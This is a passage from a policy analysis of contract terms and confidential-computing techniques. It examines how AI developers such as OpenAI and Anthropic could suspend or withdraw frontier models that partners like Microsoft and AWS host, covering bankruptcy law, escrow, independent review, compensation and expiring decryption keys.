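The clause also doesn't release OpenAI from any duty to deliver Dunnock. If Microsoft had no copy, it could demand one and promise not to run it. Microsoft would then hold a model that OpenAI wanted nobody else to have. The contract therefore needs the delivery term as well as the suspension clause.

OpenAI might dislike the third paragraph most, because it would require OpenAI to stop its own researchers from using Dunnock. But if OpenAI thought Dunnock was safe enough for its own staff, Microsoft could reasonably ask why Microsoft's researchers couldn't use it too.

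### The partner's case for continuity

Microsoft's lawyers would want to strike out much of this clause, with good reason. Microsoft has paid for access through 2032 and built products around it. A supplier that can switch off the main component at 12 hours' notice can reopen any part of the deal by threatening to do so just before a launch.

Equal treatment wouldn't necessarily protect Microsoft, because OpenAI sells to many of the same businesses. OpenAI could have a replacement ready before it gave notice, move its own customers across the same evening and leave Microsoft's customers waiting. It would also control most of the evidence, which might be too dangerous to show widely and would concern a harm that hadn't happened yet, so bad faith would be very hard to prove. Even an honest developer could be wrong, and Microsoft would bear much of the loss.

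The right would hurt Microsoft's business even if OpenAI never used it. A bank deciding whether to build its customer service on Copilot would ask how long Microsoft could guarantee the model, and Microsoft could promise only 12 hours. Sudden shutdowns can also hurt people, as the hospital case shows, so a partner that insists on continuity isn't necessarily putting profit ahead of safety.

#### Escrow and section 365(n)

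Existing practice mostly favours the partner. In a software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Without an escrow, a contract can require the supplier to deliver directly to the customer. Adams Drafting's *Licenses and Bankruptcy* suggests wording that requires a bankrupt licensor to hand over a complete copy when the licensee asks in writing.

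US bankruptcy law gives licensees further protection. A bankrupt company can "reject" a contract, or stop performing it, and court decisions in the 1980s put licensees at risk of losing their technology this way. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. The Senate report on the bill said that a licensee's rights "cannot be unilaterally cut off" through rejection.

The text in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) lets the licensee treat the contract as over or keep its rights. If it keeps them, it must continue paying any royalties it owes. Skadden (2010) notes that the retained rights cover any "embodiment" of the intellectual property, which for an AI model would presumably include the weights. The U.S. Congress's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, and confidential weights probably qualify.

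Suppose OpenAI went bankrupt on 1 June 2029 and rejected its contract with Microsoft. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, Microsoft could keep its rights to the models OpenAI had finished by then until the licence ran out. It would have no rights under the section to a model OpenAI created in July, because a licensee keeps its rights only as they stood just before the case began, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. Microsoft also could not force OpenAI to repair a dangerous model, since the section excludes most rights to make the licensor perform the contract.

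Microsoft couldn't use section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code against a pause by a solvent OpenAI. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a suspension clause already in the contract would probably still limit Microsoft's rights. But the power to suspend might pass to a trustee, whose job is to raise money for creditors and who could be tempted to sell or trade it. The companies should agree in advance that this power would pass to the Reviewer instead.

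The escrow terms need a similar correction. If the neutral company holding the weights had to release them whenever OpenAI "stopped supporting" a model, withdrawing a dangerous model could require it to send Microsoft another copy. The contract should exclude safety suspensions from the reasons for release.

### Verification, time limits and compensation

The best protection against a false safety claim is a reviewer that neither company controls, since both may have an interest in the outcome. In the Fable 5 affair, some analysts suspected Amazon of wanting to hurt a rival, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its model on sale. The companies should agree on the reviewer, its standard of proof and its deadline before any dispute. Microsoft and OpenAI never published these details for their AGI expert panel.

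The reviewer also has to test the model, and neither company will want another copy in circulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes hardware that could let an outsider run a model without free access to its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Time limits stop a developer from using a suspension to cancel a licence without saying so. But they are risky, because a dangerous ability doesn't disappear after 30 days. Under the sample clause, Dunnock would come back into use if the Reviewer resigned or missed a renewal date. A safer clause would keep the model off until the Reviewer had ruled, and make the developer pay more for each week of delay it caused.

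Compensation has to discourage false claims without making honest ones ruinous. Suppose Microsoft loses $10 million a day while Dunnock is off, and the Reviewer takes all seven days to decide. OpenAI would owe $70 million if the Reviewer rejected its claim. Its expected cost would be $63 million if it invented a danger and had a 10% chance of persuading the Reviewer, but $14 million if it had a good case and an 80% chance. OpenAI might accept the lower figure, especially if the companies spread the cost by raising the cap on its revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

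Even an upheld suspension could be expensive for Anthropic. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, and a long withdrawal of Claude would make any target harder to reach. Google, the partner bound by the suspension, is also an investor that might withhold money because of it. Anthropic should ask that days lost to an upheld suspension not count against it when the targets are assessed. Otherwise, it might hesitate to use its right to suspend.

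### How a developer could keep the key

A suspension clause depends on the partner's obedience. Encryption can reverse the position, so that the model stops unless the developer or a neutral third party allows it to continue. The necessary technology is known as confidential computing, and Nvidia has published a design that uses it to run a developer's model on a customer's premises. The basic steps are these:

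1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the partner the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The partner starts an approved program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operator can't normally read.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
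4. A key-release service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the developer's approved list. If they match, it sends the key to the protected environment.
5. The program decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the weights stay protected throughout on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including while they travel between chips. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer sets the conditions for releasing the decryption key, and the company operating the machines never gets the key or the unencrypted weights.

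With this design, a developer could enforce several of the six terms directly. OpenAI could send Dunnock to Microsoft weeks before launch and release the key only after its safety tests. A fine-tuning program would have a different fingerprint from the approved program, so it would not receive the key. Distillation is harder to prevent because the partner must have access to the model's answers in order to sell them. But the approved program could withhold the probabilities behind each answer, which would remove a host's main advantage over an ordinary customer.

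#### Permissions that expire

Refusing to release the decryption key stops a model from starting, but it doesn't necessarily stop one that is already running, because the machine running it has already decrypted the weights. To withdraw permission from a running model, the developer has to make the permission expire. For example, the approved program could request new permission every six hours, and erase its key and shut down if the request failed.

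If Anthropic refused all renewals for Pipit from noon, the last machines would stop by 6 p.m. With renewals spread evenly through the day, the average machine would run for another three hours. A shorter permission period would stop the model faster but also make accidental outages more likely. With a five-minute permission, a brief fault in Anthropic's key service could stop Pipit at every hospital and airline using it. AWS would reasonably want backup key services, and perhaps a neutral company to run them, so that Anthropic couldn't cut off customers without following the suspension clause.

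Expiry also helps with deletion, because once every machine has erased its key and the key service has destroyed the original, all the encrypted copies are unreadable, including any that AWS has lost track of. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a working service in which the hardware's encryption keys disappear when the protected environment shuts down.

#### Who vouches for the hardware

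Attestation requires trusting the chip's maker, which provides the signature. This is a problem if the maker is also the partner. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Maia 200 chips, and Anthropic has committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips. In a dispute over a model on those chips, the developer would rely on the partner's own hardware for an accurate record of what the partner was running. Nvidia's chips avoid this particular conflict of interest.

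The developer can at least choose who checks the signature. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that Google Cloud customers could have Intel check a protected environment before the customers release their keys to it, so Google makes no decision at that step.

### What companies use and what they are still developing

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing for AI. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips as supported, and puts their speed at up to 98% of normal. Nvidia's Rubin system protects 72 AI chips as a single unit, which is probably enough to run very large models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argued in April 2026 that confidential computing suited smaller models, because most systems protected only ordinary processors, but that is becoming out of date.

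Some developers use the technology to protect weights on other companies' machines. Nvidia says that Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, does so with Dell for models that run on customers' premises. The Canadian developer Cohere offers an encrypted version of its Model Vault service, mainly to assure customers that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see their data. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outside auditors can check it. A partner could use the same kind of audit to confirm that the approved program stops only when the contract allows.

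There is less evidence for OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude on Bedrock. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) described "major collaborations" under way between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and Amazon, to bring confidential computing into regular service. It also called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial", and named managing keys at scale and monitoring a sealed system as obstacles. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a design for keeping weights secret from a cloud host, but that doesn't show that it is in use. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic can now stop a partner's copy of a model from running by withholding a key.

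Microsoft has some of the technology needed to enforce a pause. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a confidential Azure service for running language models, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model and software. OpenAI could use a list like that to enforce a pause if it had the right to remove a model from it. If only Microsoft could edit the list, customers could see what was running, but OpenAI would have no control over it.

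A newer Nvidia product, Confidential Bare Metal, might suit frontier developers better. It launched on 21 October 2026 and lets a developer manage its own software on dedicated machines in someone else's data centre (新浪网, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). Google Cloud is extending its support to some of its Blackwell machines, and Cohere plans to use the product in Model Vault. If Anthropic ran Claude this way inside AWS, it could switch a model off without asking AWS. But AWS would lose much of its independence as a host, and the customers who chose Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic would need new assurances.

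Stronger controls are still proposals. One is a licence tied to particular chips, so that the weights won't run anywhere else. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes this idea as novel. Another proposal is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store and run a model but have no function for copying the weights out. Gekker and colleagues think a complete version is probably several years from production, and they warn that even with one, a customer could distil the model from its answers.

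### Physical custody and disconnected systems

Confidential computing protects mainly against people who control a machine's software. It is weaker against a cloud partner, which controls the machine itself and owns the building it sits in. Nvidia lists physical attacks among the things its design doesn't prevent, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that users have to judge the security of the building separately.

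This limit matters less in a contract dispute than it would with a thief. Microsoft or Amazon might honestly believe that a vague clause let it keep serving a model for another month, but not that it was entitled to break into sealed hardware. A break-in would also probably require several engineers to keep the secret. If Anthropic held the encryption key, Pipit would stop and AWS, rather than Anthropic, would have to go to court to get it back.

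A pause is harder to enforce on disconnected systems. Banks, armies and intelligence agencies sometimes run models on networks with no outside connection. Google has sold Gemini in this form since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). A developer can't send such a system an order to stop, and the system can't connect to renew its permission every six hours.

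The developer could instead issue a long-lasting permission and have someone deliver each renewal by hand. But a customer that cut its network off for security wouldn't want the model to fail because a courier was late, so the permission might have to last 90 days. If the developer renewed it on 1 March and discovered a serious danger on 10 March, the model could keep running until 30 May. For the remaining 81 days, the developer would have to rely on the customer to switch it off.
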